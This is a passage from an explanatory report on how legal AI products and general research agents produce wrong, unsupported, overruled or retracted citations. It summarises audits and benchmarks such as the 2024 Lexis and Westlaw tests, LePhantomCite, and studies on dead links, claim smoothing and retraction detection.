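Demir also tested four "decision models", which give a probability for each option instead of writing text. The most cautious, TypeSafe's Jev 1.14, chose a holding in 30% of the items where none was correct. But it also abstained on 26% of the items where the correct holding was available, compared with 4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. A system can avoid every wrong citation by never answering, so evaluations need to count both wrong choices and unnecessary abstentions.

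### Is a second opinion worth the extra reviews?

Demir combines the two errors in a simple formula:

> cost = k × wrong citations + needless reviews

A needless review happens when the system sends an item to a person even though the correct holding was among the options. The number k is how many needless reviews are as bad as one wrong citation.

The formula lets us compare two ways of using Gemini 3.8 Flash. The first is to accept every answer. The second is to accept an answer only if Perplexity's decision model, pplx-decider v1.2, independently chooses the same option, and to send the rest to a person.

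| Per 100 items | Gemini alone | Gemini with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong citations | 18.4 | 9.4 |
| Needless reviews | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Cost if k = 1 | 21.4 | 22.1 |
| Cost if k = 5 | 95.0 | 59.7 |
| Cost if k = 10 | 187.0 | 106.7 |

The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations but adds 9.7 needless reviews. The second opinion is therefore worth having if a wrong citation is more than about 1.1 times (9.7 / 9.0) as bad as a needless review. Running pplx-decider adds only about 1% to the computing bill.

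This calculation leaves out the time spent on useful reviews, where the right holding is missing and the disagreement stops Gemini's wrong answer. The second model prevents 9.0 wrong citations per 100 items, so it can add at most 9.0 such reviews. Even if each took as long as a needless review, the break-even point would rise only to about 2.1.

The break-even point also depends on how often the right authority is missing. Demir removed it from 31% of the items. If it were missing less often, the second model would have fewer wrong citations to prevent but would still flag many correct ones, so k would have to be higher to justify using the second model.

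A second model helps because different models tend to fail on different questions. In *When Citations Mislead?*, Demir and Canbaz found 290 claims, out of 3,396, that at least three of the seven models got wrong, but only 8 that all seven got wrong. Agreement still doesn't prove an answer is right, since the two models in Demir's test agreed on a wrong holding in more than 9% of the items. They could also agree on a holding that a later court had overruled, because the test doesn't cover whether a case is still good law.

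We can apply the same formula to the overruling results by counting each overruling that a model wrongly denied as a wrong citation and each "unknown" as a needless review. GPT-5 then has 55 wrong citations and 3 needless reviews, while Gemini 2.5 Pro has 5 and 131. Gemini is the better choice when k is above about 2.6, even though its accuracy was 33 percentage points lower.

Demir knows of no measurement of k in legal research, and k will vary with how people use the answers. If a lawyer reads every cited case before filing, a wrong citation may be little worse than a needless review, because the lawyer will find the error. If nobody reads the cases, the error can end up in a court filing or a published report, where it may be hundreds of times worse than having to look up the case.

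## Tests of legal AI products and automatic citation checkers

The companies that own the big case databases and citators sell AI research tools that answer questions using the companies' own documents. Other tools check finished drafts for bad citations. Researchers have tested both kinds, but the best-known figures for the research tools date from 2024.

### The first audit of commercial products

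Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination-Free?*, tested legal AI products whose publishers had advertised them as largely free of hallucinations. They publicly registered 202 questions before the test so that they couldn't later select the ones the products got wrong. Eighty were general research questions, and 70 concerned differences between courts or changes in the law, including overruled cases. Another 22 contained a false premise, and 30 asked for simple facts, such as who wrote an opinion.

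The researchers typed each question into the products and graded the answers by hand. They called an answer hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support its claims. They counted a citation to an overruled case as unsupported, so the definition covered whether a cited case existed, supported the claim and was still valid. They graded refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete.

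| Product (spring 2024) | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, without a legal database, hallucinated more often than any of the three tools. But on the questions each tool answered, the two Thomson Reuters products were not significantly more reliable than GPT-4. Westlaw's answers averaged 350 words and Lexis's 219, so Westlaw's had more chances to include a false statement, and a single false statement counted as a hallucination.

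### Answers based on overruled or misread cases

In a trial run before the main test, Lexis+ AI explained when courts apply the "undue burden" standard to abortion laws, although the Supreme Court had abandoned that standard in 2022 when it overruled *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*. The product cited *Planned Parenthood v. Reynolds*, which no court had overturned and which had a positive Shepard's symbol. The symbol was correct for *Reynolds*, but the answer relied on that case's discussion of *Casey* and so stated a rule that was no longer law.

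Ask Practical Law AI made the same mistake even though it had found the right material. All three articles it cited discussed the overruling, and one had "Overturning of Roe v. Wade" in its title. In another answer, Lexis+ AI presented *Arturo D.*, a California decision on car searches, as good law and cited in support *People v. Lopez*, the case that overturned *Arturo D.*

Other answers misrepresented cases that were still valid. Westlaw's tool gave the opposite of the Supreme Court's holding in *Robers v. United States*. It presented an argument as an appeals court's ruling when the court had rejected that argument. It also described Nebraska's supreme court as having reversed a US Supreme Court decision on federal law, which no state court can do.

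Magesh and colleagues attributed 38% of Lexis's hallucinations and 23% of Westlaw's at least partly to inapplicable authority, meaning a source from the wrong court or place, about the wrong statute, or since overruled. That works out to about 6% of all questions for Lexis (38% of its 17% overall hallucination rate) and 8% for Westlaw (23% of its 33% rate). The two products were therefore closer on this kind of error than their overall rates suggest, though overruled cases are only part of those figures.

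### What the publishers objected to

The first version of the study, released in May 2024, tested Ask Practical Law AI, which searches only a collection of guides and checklists, instead of Westlaw's main AI research tool. LawNext (2024) pointed out that the study quoted a Westlaw executive's claim that hallucinations had fallen "to nearly zero" without mentioning that he was talking about the Westlaw tool. In *Stanford GenAI Study Debacle* (2024), Thomson Reuters told Artificial Lawyer that researchers should use a product for its intended purpose and agree on benchmarks with the industry.

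The researchers replied that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. The company's objection was still fair, and it helps explain why Ask Practical Law AI left so many questions unanswered. But the company then let the researchers test Westlaw's main tool, and LawNext (2024) reported in June that it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

Thomson Reuters then said its own tests showed about 90% accuracy "based on how our customers use it", according to Artificial Lawyer's *Thomson Reuters Contradicts Stanford GenAI Study* (2024). Both this figure and the 42% could be right, because Magesh and colleagues chose hard questions and didn't claim to measure the error rate in everyday use. If one customer question in seven were as hard as theirs, and the tool got 98% of the others right, its overall accuracy would be 90%. But outsiders can't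 check the company's questions or grading, and lawyers would still get the lower accuracy on hard questions.

### Newer tests

The products have changed a great deal since then. LexisNexis released its Protégé assistant in January 2025, and Thomson Reuters released CoCounsel Legal that August. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the 2024 tests cover neither. Yet writers still cite the old rates. *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?* (2026) repeated the one-in-six figure in August, and Demir gave the 17–33% range in October.

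The newest independent test of Westlaw and Lexis products, *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026), concerns statutes. It put 1,647 yes-or-no questions about state unemployment insurance laws to each company's tool for comparing the law across all fifty states. Westlaw's tool answered 58% correctly and Lexis's 64%. Westlaw's found 91% of the laws that existed, but half of its "yes" answers were wrong. Lexis's gave fewer false positives but found only 29%.

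Westlaw accepted only 300 characters per question, so the researchers had to shorten the background there but could give it to Lexis in full. Their answer key, which federal lawyers had compiled, also missed some laws. Correcting it raised the accuracy of STARA, a research tool some of the same researchers had helped develop, from 83% to 92%. They didn't make the same corrections for the commercial tools, but a similar gain would still leave Westlaw at 67% and Lexis at 73%.

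No comparable recent test seems to cover the two companies' case-law research. In October 2025 the benchmarking company Vals AI put 200 US legal research questions to ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage. The AI tools matched or exceeded lawyers' accuracy, according to LawNext (2025). The test did not include the market leaders (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI's benchmarking report for legal research is out*). LexisNexis had withdrawn from an earlier Vals study, saying that a product upgrade had made the results out of date (Artificial Lawyer, *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study*, 2025). That may well have been true, but a company that upgrades often could give the same reason for withdrawing from any study.

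A public defender interviewed for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?* (2025) said that the Westlaw and Lexis assistants often cite cases that don't support their answers, for example on whether Missouri recognizes temporary insanity. One lawyer's experience can't establish an error rate, but it is consistent with the kind of mistake that Magesh and colleagues found. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) notes that evaluations of legal AI appear slowly and that each covers specific tools and tasks.

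### How products use a citator

A publisher can connect its AI tool to its citator at three points. It can remove cases with serious warnings before they reach the model, give the model the warnings along with the cases, or attach signals to the citations after the model writes its answer. The companies publish little about their designs. Westlaw's 2024 tool could retrieve KeyCite markers as well as cases, and Lexis+ AI showed Shepard's symbols in its list of citations.

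Magesh and colleagues suspected that Westlaw's tool added citations after writing its answer and left out any case its citator had red-flagged. In one answer, the tool stated an exception to a rule about when courts of equity can decide other legal questions, but cited nothing for it. The wording appeared further down the search results, in a Missouri decision that the state's supreme court had overruled on that point. If they are right, the citator check removed the citation but left the bad law in the answer, so a lawyer would have had neither a case to look up nor a warning.

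The other designs have problems too. Removing every red-flagged case would lose the part of *Chevron* that is still good law but keep older decisions that applied the overruled part. A model could take the overruled rule from those decisions, as Lexis+ AI did from *Reynolds*. Giving the model the warnings seems better, but the model then has to work out which point of law each warning concerns.

Software can check that a citation leads to a real document and show its signal. The lawyer still has to confirm that the document supports the sentence and that the signal concerns the same point. LexisNexis made a similar distinction in 2024, when it promised linked citations free of hallucinations but "not perfection." It now advertises that *Lexis+ with Protégé* produces a "review-ready" draft grounded in authoritative sources. Thomson Reuters describes CoCounsel Legal as grounded in Westlaw and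 Practical Law content. Ask Practical Law AI's answer about *Casey* was also grounded in the company's content. Demir reports that in October 2026 a federal court reviewed filings whose author admitted taking statements from a Westlaw AI tool without confirming them.

Someone building an AI agent outside these companies has fewer options. LexisNexis's 2023 terms prohibited automated access to its service, so an agent could not simply look up each case in Shepard's. CourtListener lets software search its opinions for free, but it doesn't show whether a case is still good law. The Free Law Project is working toward an open citator, which would help, and companies such as Filevine and vLex sell their own citators.

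### A benchmark for citation checkers

Liu and colleagues built LePhantomCite, a set of 1,300 short texts, to test whether AI can find bad citations in a draft. A thousand of the texts are excerpts from federal appeals briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, before lawyers could have used ChatGPT. The researchers planted errors in half of these excerpts. The other 300 texts are case descriptions that language models wrote for an earlier study by Dahl and colleagues, and most of these descriptions are wrong.

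They gave GPT-5 tools to search CourtListener and the web, open opinions and look for passages in them. It kept a running list of the citations it had confirmed, rejected or not yet settled. They also tested Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Opus 4.8 with similar tools. The last two columns show the share of each kind of error the agents found.

| Error | How it differs from a correct citation | GPT-5 agent | Claude Code |
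|---|---|---|---|
| Nonexistent citation | Leads to no real case | 100% | 94% |
| Mismatched name | Name and number belong to different cases | 100% | 84% |
| Wrong page | Right case, wrong supporting page | 53% | 4% |
| Misquotation | One or two words replaced by synonyms | 95% | 72% |
| Misrepresented content | Case doesn't support the statement | 83% | 66% |

GPT-5 used an average of 15.3 steps per excerpt, although half the excerpts cited no more than two cases. It sometimes repeated a failed search, and it hit the 30-step limit in 29.5% of the excerpts. Free databases caused some of the trouble with page numbers, because about a fifth of the opinions the agents retrieved had no usable text or no page numbering.

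The five categories leave out overruled and vacated decisions. One excerpt cites *Fletcher v. District of Columbia* and notes that the court later vacated the judgment. The researchers changed the page number and the description of the ruling but kept the note. Deleting it would have created a validity error. Researchers could build a test for such errors with little effort by removing similar notes from real briefs.

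The benchmark could penalize a checker for finding outdated law. It counts citations the researchers did not alter as correct, except for a few in which they later found typos. If a 2015 brief cited *Chevron* for deference, a checker that warned that *Loper Bright* has since overruled it would be marked as raising a false alarm. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) proposes the better standard of whether the authority supports the claim in the relevant court, on the relevant date, given the status of the source.

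### Why most warnings could be wrong

The GPT-5 agent found 84.4% of the planted errors, which is its recall. Its F1 score was 55.0%. F1 combines recall with precision, the share of warnings that are right:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A checker needs both to be high to get a good score. Rearranging the formula gives the agent's precision:

> precision = F1 × recall / (2 × recall − F1) = 0.550 × 0.844 / (1.688 − 0.550) ≈ 0.41

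Liu and colleagues report the same precision, 40.8%, so about three in five warnings were false alarms. Claude Code had a recall of 62.8%, a precision of 76.1% and an F1 of 68.8%.

Precision also depends on how common errors are. About a quarter of the citations in LePhantomCite are bad (1,107 of 4,499), probably far more than in most briefs. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, for instance, the newer ChatGPT models invented or mismatched about 1% to 7% of their citations.

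Out of 1,000 citations with the benchmark's mix, 246 would be bad and 754 good. The GPT-5 agent would find 208 of the bad ones. If 41% of its warnings were right, it would also raise about 301 false alarms, or 40 for every 100 good citations. The table assumes that this false-alarm rate and the agent's recall stay the same as errors become rarer.

| Bad citations per 1,000 | GPT-5 agent: found | False alarms | Warnings that are right | Claude Code: found | False alarms | Warnings that are right |
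|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 246 | 208 | 301 | 41% | 154 | 49 | 76% |
| 50 | 42 | 380 | 10% | 31 | 61 | 34% |
| 10 | 8 | 396 | 2% | 6 | 64 | 9% |

If 10 of every 1,000 citations were bad, a lawyer using the GPT-5 agent would look into about 400 warnings to find 8 errors. For half of its warnings to be right, the agent would have to raise false alarms on fewer than 1% of good citations. These estimates are rough because one citation can produce several warnings, about its page, its quotation and the statement it supports.

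A lawyer can't choose a checker by F1, because the choice depends on how much worse it is to miss an error than to look into a false alarm, as in Demir's formula for wrong answers and needless reviews. With the benchmark's mix of good and bad citations, the GPT-5 agent is the better choice if a missed error is more than about 5 times as bad as a false alarm. With 10 bad citations per 1,000, a missed error would have to be more than about 150 times as bad. Missing a fabricated case in a court filing might be that much worse, but missing a wrong page number usually isn't.

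Some false alarms came from gaps in the database. The test excerpts included 132 correct citations that CourtListener couldn't find. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 66% of them as errors, the GPT-5 agent 25%, and Claude Code about 11%. The stronger agents looked elsewhere before deciding. The GPT-5 agent confirmed one unpublished case, *Walters v. Benedict College*, by finding another court document that cited it. But the same method could wrongly confirm an invented case that a judge had cited by mistake, like the two in the California dog dispute.

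### Checking whether a source supports a claim

Demir reports that 933 of the matters on Charlotin's list in October 2026, or 42%, involved a real authority that didn't support the point it was cited for. PARCEL, which Demir and Canbaz built from New York opinions, tests only for this problem. The best model tested classified 97% of the claims correctly, though missing support was harder to detect than contradiction.

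To make the claims realistic, Demir and Canbaz took examples from real appeals briefs and had a model write similar ones about recent decisions. They then altered the claims in seven ways. The tested models did best, at 97% on average, when an altered claim contradicted the limits a court had put on its ruling, such as by changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of". They did worst, at 72%, when a claim described the court as discussing a precedent it never mentioned. Llama 3.3 70B got only 24% of those right, while Gemini 3 Flash preview got 95%.

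That weakness matters for validity checks too. A model that accepts a plausible but absent precedent could report that a later court had followed or overruled a case when the opinion never mentioned it. A checker can guard against this by requiring a quote of the passage in which the court names the case, then searching the opinion for that quote.

PARCEL also gives models the right opinion, which a checker normally has to find. The GPT-5 agent in LePhantomCite had to find the opinion and check the claim against it, and it missed about one in six misrepresentations. The two tests use different models and claims, so the difference in their results doesn't measure how much harder searching makes the task. But the 97% figure better reflects how a checker would perform with a complete library than with a free one.

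### Who can afford to check

US court opinions are in the public domain, but no free service has all of them. The federal courts' system, PACER, charges by the page, and Liu and colleagues cite commercial searches that cost up to $100 each. CourtListener is free but incomplete, and it often lacks the official page numbers that lawyers must cite. A checker that relies on it will miss some errors and flag some real cases as suspect, no matter how good its model is.

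A lawyer with Westlaw can clear up a false alarm in a minute or two, but a pro se litigant may have no way to tell whether a missing case is invented or just absent from the free database. Liu and colleagues warn that heavier sanctions could lead these litigants to give up AI while professionals with subscriptions keep using it. They also suggest that hiring a lawyer might be cheaper and less risky.

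They propose free public access to all case law, better court guidance on AI for self-represented litigants, and automatic checkers that courts and the public can use. Their model for free access is Canada, where the nonprofit CanLII publishes judgments from every jurisdiction, with nearly complete coverage since 2001. An Ontario tribunal could therefore write that confirming a case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII."

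Canada's experience also shows the limits of free access. Most of the Canadian cases in National Magazine's count involved people without lawyers, so many of them either didn't know about the simple search or didn't run it. Court guidance might help. But even a complete free library wouldn't replace a citator.

Researchers face restrictions as well. Magesh and colleagues had to enter every question by hand, and they note that the law firm Paul Weiss evaluated an AI product called Harvey without publishing the results. Lawyers therefore have to judge these tools mostly from advertising and a few outside tests. Magesh and colleagues kept half of their data private so that future researchers could test products on questions the models hadn't seen. Researchers could run those questions on the current Lexis and Westlaw tools to replace the 2024 figures without having to write new ones.

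## What measurements of research agents outside law show

General research agents mostly cite web pages and journal articles, which have no equivalent of Shepard's or KeyCite. The lawyer's three checks still apply, and researchers have measured how well agents do on each, though usually one at a time.

### Dead and invented links

For *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch collected the web addresses that ten AI systems cited when answering 100 research questions. Two were research agents from Google and OpenAI, and the other eight were language models with a search tool. When an address didn't work, the researchers looked for it in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They counted the page as real but gone if the archive had a copy, and the address as hallucinated if it didn't.

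Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of the addresses were dead, and 3.0% to 13.3% were apparently invented. The archive doesn't save every page, so some of the addresses counted as invented may once have worked.

The two agents together invented 10.7% of their addresses, compared with 4.8% for the simpler systems, but the gap comes from Google's agent, which ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro. It invented 13.3% of its addresses and supplied nearly three-quarters of the two agents' total. OpenAI's agent invented 3.5%, a lower rate than six of the eight simpler systems. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they couldn't see inside either product.

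In a larger test, three models answered questions from experts in 32 fields and cited 168,021 web addresses, about 8% of which were dead. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share of dead links ranged from 4% in mathematics to 17% in healthcare and medicine, where readers may most need to check them.

The researchers then gave the three models a program called urlhealth, which tests addresses in much the same way, and let them correct their own answers to 435 questions. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The program couldn't classify another 10–20% of the addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors. When the researchers opened 600 of these unclassified addresses in a real browser, 11% were dead, so the true rates of dead links after correction were probably between 1% and 3%.

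The tool works only if the model acts on its warnings. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the program had already rejected, and 48 invented addresses remained after up to 14 rounds of correction. The experiment also didn't test whether the final links supported the answers. An agent could do well in the experiment by replacing a dead link with a working page that doesn't support the sentence citing it.

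### Working links that don't support the claim

Newer systems rarely cite dead links, but they often cite pages that don't contain what they claim. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, had 14 models write cited reports on questions from a set of 130. A program matched each claim to its citation and fetched the cited page. A language model then judged whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the scores for half of the models:

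| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 99% | 96% | 77% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98% | 92% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 84% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |
| OSS-120B (open model) | 84% | 69% | 24% |

A reader who clicks on a few links and skims the pages would therefore think these reports are much better than they are. Newer models don't always score higher. GPT-5.4 scored lower on facts than GPT-5.2, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored lower than Opus 4.5.

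A failed claim may still be true, because the judge also failed claims that the page didn't mention and those it was unsure about. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, including some that the citation may not belong to. These rules lower the scores, but someone trying to verify such a sentence would also have no source.

Models can do better when someone gives them a source and asks about one claim. Most of the models that Demir and Canbaz tested on New York court opinions classified about 90% or more of the claims correctly. Agents may not be using this ability, because nothing makes them go back and compare each finished sentence with its source.

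Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls, such as searches, an agent could make. The share of claims with factual support fell as the limit rose:

| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 79% | 80% |
| 10 | 46% | 74% |
| 50 | 38% | 61% |
| 100 | 37% | 59% |
| 150 | 17% | 58% |

The average fall was 42 percentage points, while the scores for working links and relevance stayed above 92%. The researchers think the models had more information than they could keep track of. Longer searches may also have led the models to make more specific claims, which are harder to support. The test covered only two models, and some of Claude's percentages could have come from samples of fewer than 50 citations, so the exact shape of its decline means little.

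### Conclusions that leave out the qualifications

A page can support part of a conclusion that other evidence limits. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) uses "smoothing" for conclusions that are more decisive than the cited documents allow. In one report, an agent wrote that a method for training AI across several institutions "fundamentally resolves" the problem that their data differ. The evidence showed that the method reduces the problem but still works less well as the differences grow. The government lawyer's selective quotations in *Precision Specialty Metals* similarly distorted real opinions.

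To measure smoothing, the researchers extracted the main conclusions from reports by seven systems. For each conclusion, one AI agent searched the cited documents for support, and another searched them for limits and counterevidence. A language model compared the conclusion with both sets of evidence and scored it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. The researchers treated scores of 3 or more as material smoothing and 4 or more as severe. The table gives the results for the largest of four question sets.

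| System | Material or severe | Severe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Two people scored 73 of the conclusions themselves. They gave the same score 58% of the time and came within one point 96% of the time. One of them confirmed only 62% of the conclusions that the model had scored at 3 or more, so the true shares may be lower than those in the table. Agents smoothed more when a user asked which of two approaches was more promising, since that wording pushes them to choose one.

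One cause seems to be that agents don't read most of what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 95 of the 496 documents it cited (19%), and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 34 of 1,458 (2%). For the rest, Luna relied on search snippets, which were typically about 585 characters long and unlikely to include a study's limitations.

The researchers then had both models write new reports under different conditions. Some reports came from the full text of the documents the model had originally cited, and some came with instructions to match the strength of each claim to the evidence. The figures are the shares of conclusions with a score of 3 or more:

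| Condition | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full documents | 23% | 51% |
| Full documents with instructions | 12% | 25% |

Combining the two cut smoothing by more than half. This may also help explain why more searching lowered accuracy in Onweller and colleagues' experiment. An agent that runs more searches collects more snippets but doesn't necessarily read more pages, and it then has to write about sources it has barely read.

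### Which part of an agent makes the mistake

A research agent often consists of several smaller agents that pass material to one another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced citation errors through three open-source systems: Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit. In all three, searchers summarize web pages, researchers turn the results into notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. AI-Q also has a planner, and MS-Agent has a reporter that writes the chapters.

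Cited sources supported 58.7% of the sentences that needed a citation in AI-Q's reports, 28.5% in MS-Agent's and 7.1% in TrajectoryKit's. The researchers attributed 84.7% of AI-Q's errors to its orchestrator component, nearly all the rest to its researcher component, and none to its planner. They attributed 52.6% of MS-Agent's errors to its orchestrator and the rest to its reporter, and all of TrajectoryKit's errors to its orchestrator.

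Other agents can make more mistakes than the orchestrator. When Hirsch and colleagues checked each part of AI-Q against the material it had received, they found mistakes in 71% of the researcher's sentences and 31% of the orchestrator's. Many of the researcher's mistakes never reached the report. The tracing method may also exaggerate the orchestrator's share, because it works backward from the finished report and stops at the first agent that made a mistake. If the orchestrator dropped a citation from a sentence that the researcher had already got wrong, the method counts the mistake only against the orchestrator.

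Most errors in AI-Q and MS-Agent were missing or incomplete citations. MS-Agent, for instance, sometimes cited its own reporter's notes instead of a source. But 95% of TrajectoryKit's errors were hallucinations, often precise statistics attributed to sources that didn't contain them. TrajectoryKit uses a small model throughout, which probably explains the difference.

Agents that summarized one document at a time made the fewest mistakes, in 1% to 15% of their output. AI-Q's searcher, which summarized all the results of a search together, made mistakes in 62% of its sentences. Hirsch and colleagues therefore tried giving AI-Q's orchestrator extracts from the original pages instead of the researcher's notes. In a separate test, they told it not to use information without a citation. Each change raised the share of supported sentences from about 65% to 70%. The test had only 50 questions and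 standard errors of three to four points, so the true gain could be much smaller, but both changes are easy to make.

### How journals withdraw a paper

For the validity check, the closest scientific parallel to an overruled case is a retracted paper. When a journal retracts a paper, it publishes a notice that usually gives the reason. It normally leaves the paper online and marks it as retracted, often in the title, but copies people have already downloaded don't change.

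Crossref, a nonprofit that registers permanent identifiers for publications, runs a service called Crossmark. Readers can click the Crossmark button on an article's page or PDF to see whether the publisher has registered a correction, retraction or other update. The service depends on publishers to report these changes. The Retraction Watch database collects retraction notices from many publishers and records the reasons for them. Crossref now distributes the database, so an AI agent can check whether a paper is listed there before citing it.

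Daily Baltic's *Paper mills may influence what AI systems tell users* (2026) reports that the database lists about 61,000 retractions from 2010 to 2025 and that journals now retract about two papers per 1,000 each year. Anton Sokolov, a doctoral student at Tallinn University of Technology who studies retracted papers, points out that these figures count only the problems people have found.

Scientists also miss retractions. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* (Gracia, 2026) reports that 53% of a random sample of retracted papers were cited a year or more after their retraction, though some of those citations may have been warnings about the retraction. It also estimates that peS2o, a collection of scientific papers used to train language models, contains about 12,200 retracted papers, and that for 79% of them nothing in the collection mentions the retraction.

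### Whether AI systems notice retractions

Models that can't search the web seldom identify retracted papers. Thelwall (2026), in *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?*, gave three open models the titles and abstracts of 161 widely discussed papers that journals had retracted at least nine months before the models' training data ended. The models identified only 12% to 18% of them as retracted, and the reasons they gave for these were usually wrong.

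The models rarely mistook an unretracted paper for a retracted one. Given the titles and abstracts of unretracted papers, they wrongly called 28 retracted and answered correctly 48,803 times, an error rate of about 0.06%. Even so, most of their warnings could be wrong in ordinary use. If 200 of 100,000 papers had been retracted, a model with that error rate that caught 18% of the retractions would find 36 and raise about 57 false alarms. Looking the papers up in a database would avoid most errors of both kinds.

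Chatbots with web access have done somewhat better, but not reliably. In *Performance of AI Tools in Citing Retracted Literature*, Labenbacher, Niederer and colleagues (2026) tested nine free tools on 15 retracted papers between June and September 2025. They asked each tool for an overview of the topic, relevant articles, and a summary of the paper. They also asked whether a journal had retracted the paper, and why. ChatGPT 5 did best, answering all five questions correctly for 8 of the 15 papers. Claude did so for 7 and Microsoft Copilot for 4.

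None of the three tools built for researchers, SciSpace, ScienceOS and Consensus, got all five right for any paper. SciSpace presented retracted papers without a warning in 8 of its 15 topic overviews. An answer that called a paper "controversial" without mentioning the retraction counted as wrong. This grading was strict but seems fair, because a reader couldn't learn from such an answer that the paper had been retracted.

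*AI misuse of retracted literature* describes another test, in which researchers wrote questions based on 93 retracted stem-cell papers. ChatGPT-4o relied on retracted papers in 74 of its answers, Grok 3 in 53 and DeepSeek in one. DeepSeek may not have found the papers, so its result doesn't show that it recognized the retractions.

Asking a chatbot to screen a list of references doesn't work well either. Retraction Watch's *AI unreliable in identifying retracted research papers, says study* describes a test in which 21 chatbots looked for retracted papers among 132 publications. Their answers were unreliable and changed when the researchers repeated the same prompt. The Scientist's *ChatGPT Fails to Flag Retracted and Problematic Articles* describes an earlier study by Thelwall, in which ChatGPT judged claims from retracted papers to be true, partly true or consistent with research almost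 two-thirds of the time, and false only 1% of the time.

There is much less evidence about research agents. In *How should academic retrieval augmented generation (RAG) systems handle retracted works? (II)*, Aaron Tay reports that the deep research modes of OpenAI, Gemini and Perplexity flagged the retraction of a well-publicized 2020 paper on mentoring. That is encouraging, but news coverage of a famous retraction is easy to find, and most retractions get no news coverage.

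Current chatbots still miss some retractions. In *When Truth Pays the Disinformation Tax* (October 2026), McIntosh and Agrawal describe asking ChatGPT for trustworthy research on soy labels and taste. ChatGPT recommended a paper by the food researcher Brian Wansink as the most directly relevant study and didn't mention that the journal had retracted it in 2017. One example can't give an error rate, but nine years was plenty of time for the retraction to reach the databases.

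*Dead Science Walking* (2026) proposes a score for testing AI systems that do research:

> score = 1 − (retracted papers cited without a warning / citations that support a claim)

A citation that discusses the retraction doesn't count against the system. Because retractions are rare, an agent that never checked for them might still score about 0.998. The score is useful only on topics where retracted papers are common, so researchers would have to deliberately choose questions on those topics.

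### Where retraction differs from overruling

A retraction usually withdraws the whole paper, so an agent can check for one with a single lookup. A court may overrule a case on one point and leave the rest, as with *Chevron*, so a lawyer has to check whether the warning applies to the point cited. Noticing a retraction should therefore be easier, but most of the tools did poorly at it.

The findings of a retracted paper can still be true. Among the retracted papers Gracia matched in peS2o, the notices cited errors or unreliable results in 27% of cases, plagiarism in 11% and duplicate publication in 10%. If a journal retracts a paper because its authors had already published the same results elsewhere, a writer can cite the original. An agent should read the notice before dropping the finding, much as a lawyer should read the decision that led to a red flag.

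Overruling and retraction also affect older work differently. A brief that cited *Chevron* in 2020 described the law correctly at the time, but a 2020 report that relied on a study with invented data was wrong from the start, because the study was never good evidence. In that respect, retracting such a study is more like discovering that a cited case is fake.

The biggest difference is that most outdated findings never get a notice. If a large trial contradicts a small one, the journal that published the small trial normally has no reason to retract it, because its authors did nothing wrong. Science has no supreme court to decide which study prevails, and researchers may disagree for years. An agent has to look for later studies and compare their size and methods. A clean result from the Retraction Watch database is therefore weak evidence that a finding still holds, much weaker than a clean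 citator report is for a case.

Corrections to laws and technical standards resemble overruling more closely in one way, because an official body replaces a particular passage and dates the change. Gracia tested five models on 59 serious corrections to European Union laws. The French text of one directive, for example, had required employers to keep certain records for at least one year when it should have been two. Without any documents, the models usually gave neither version. When they did give one, it was the uncorrected version 45% of the time.

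He then showed the models both versions and asked which one applied. They chose the corrected text 53% of the time, little better than guessing. Once each passage had a date and a label marking it as the original or the correction, the four larger models chose correctly 99–100% of the time. The smallest, Mistral 7B, chose correctly 65% of the time.

Gracia co-founded a company that sells related tools, and an AI model did most of the classification in his study. The labels also made the final task easy. Still, the result suggests that capable models can use a clear statement of a source's status and mainly need software to supply it. A warning somewhere in the retrieved text may not be enough. Ask Practical Law AI gave the old *Casey* rule even though it had found articles about the overruling.

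### Testing the whole chain

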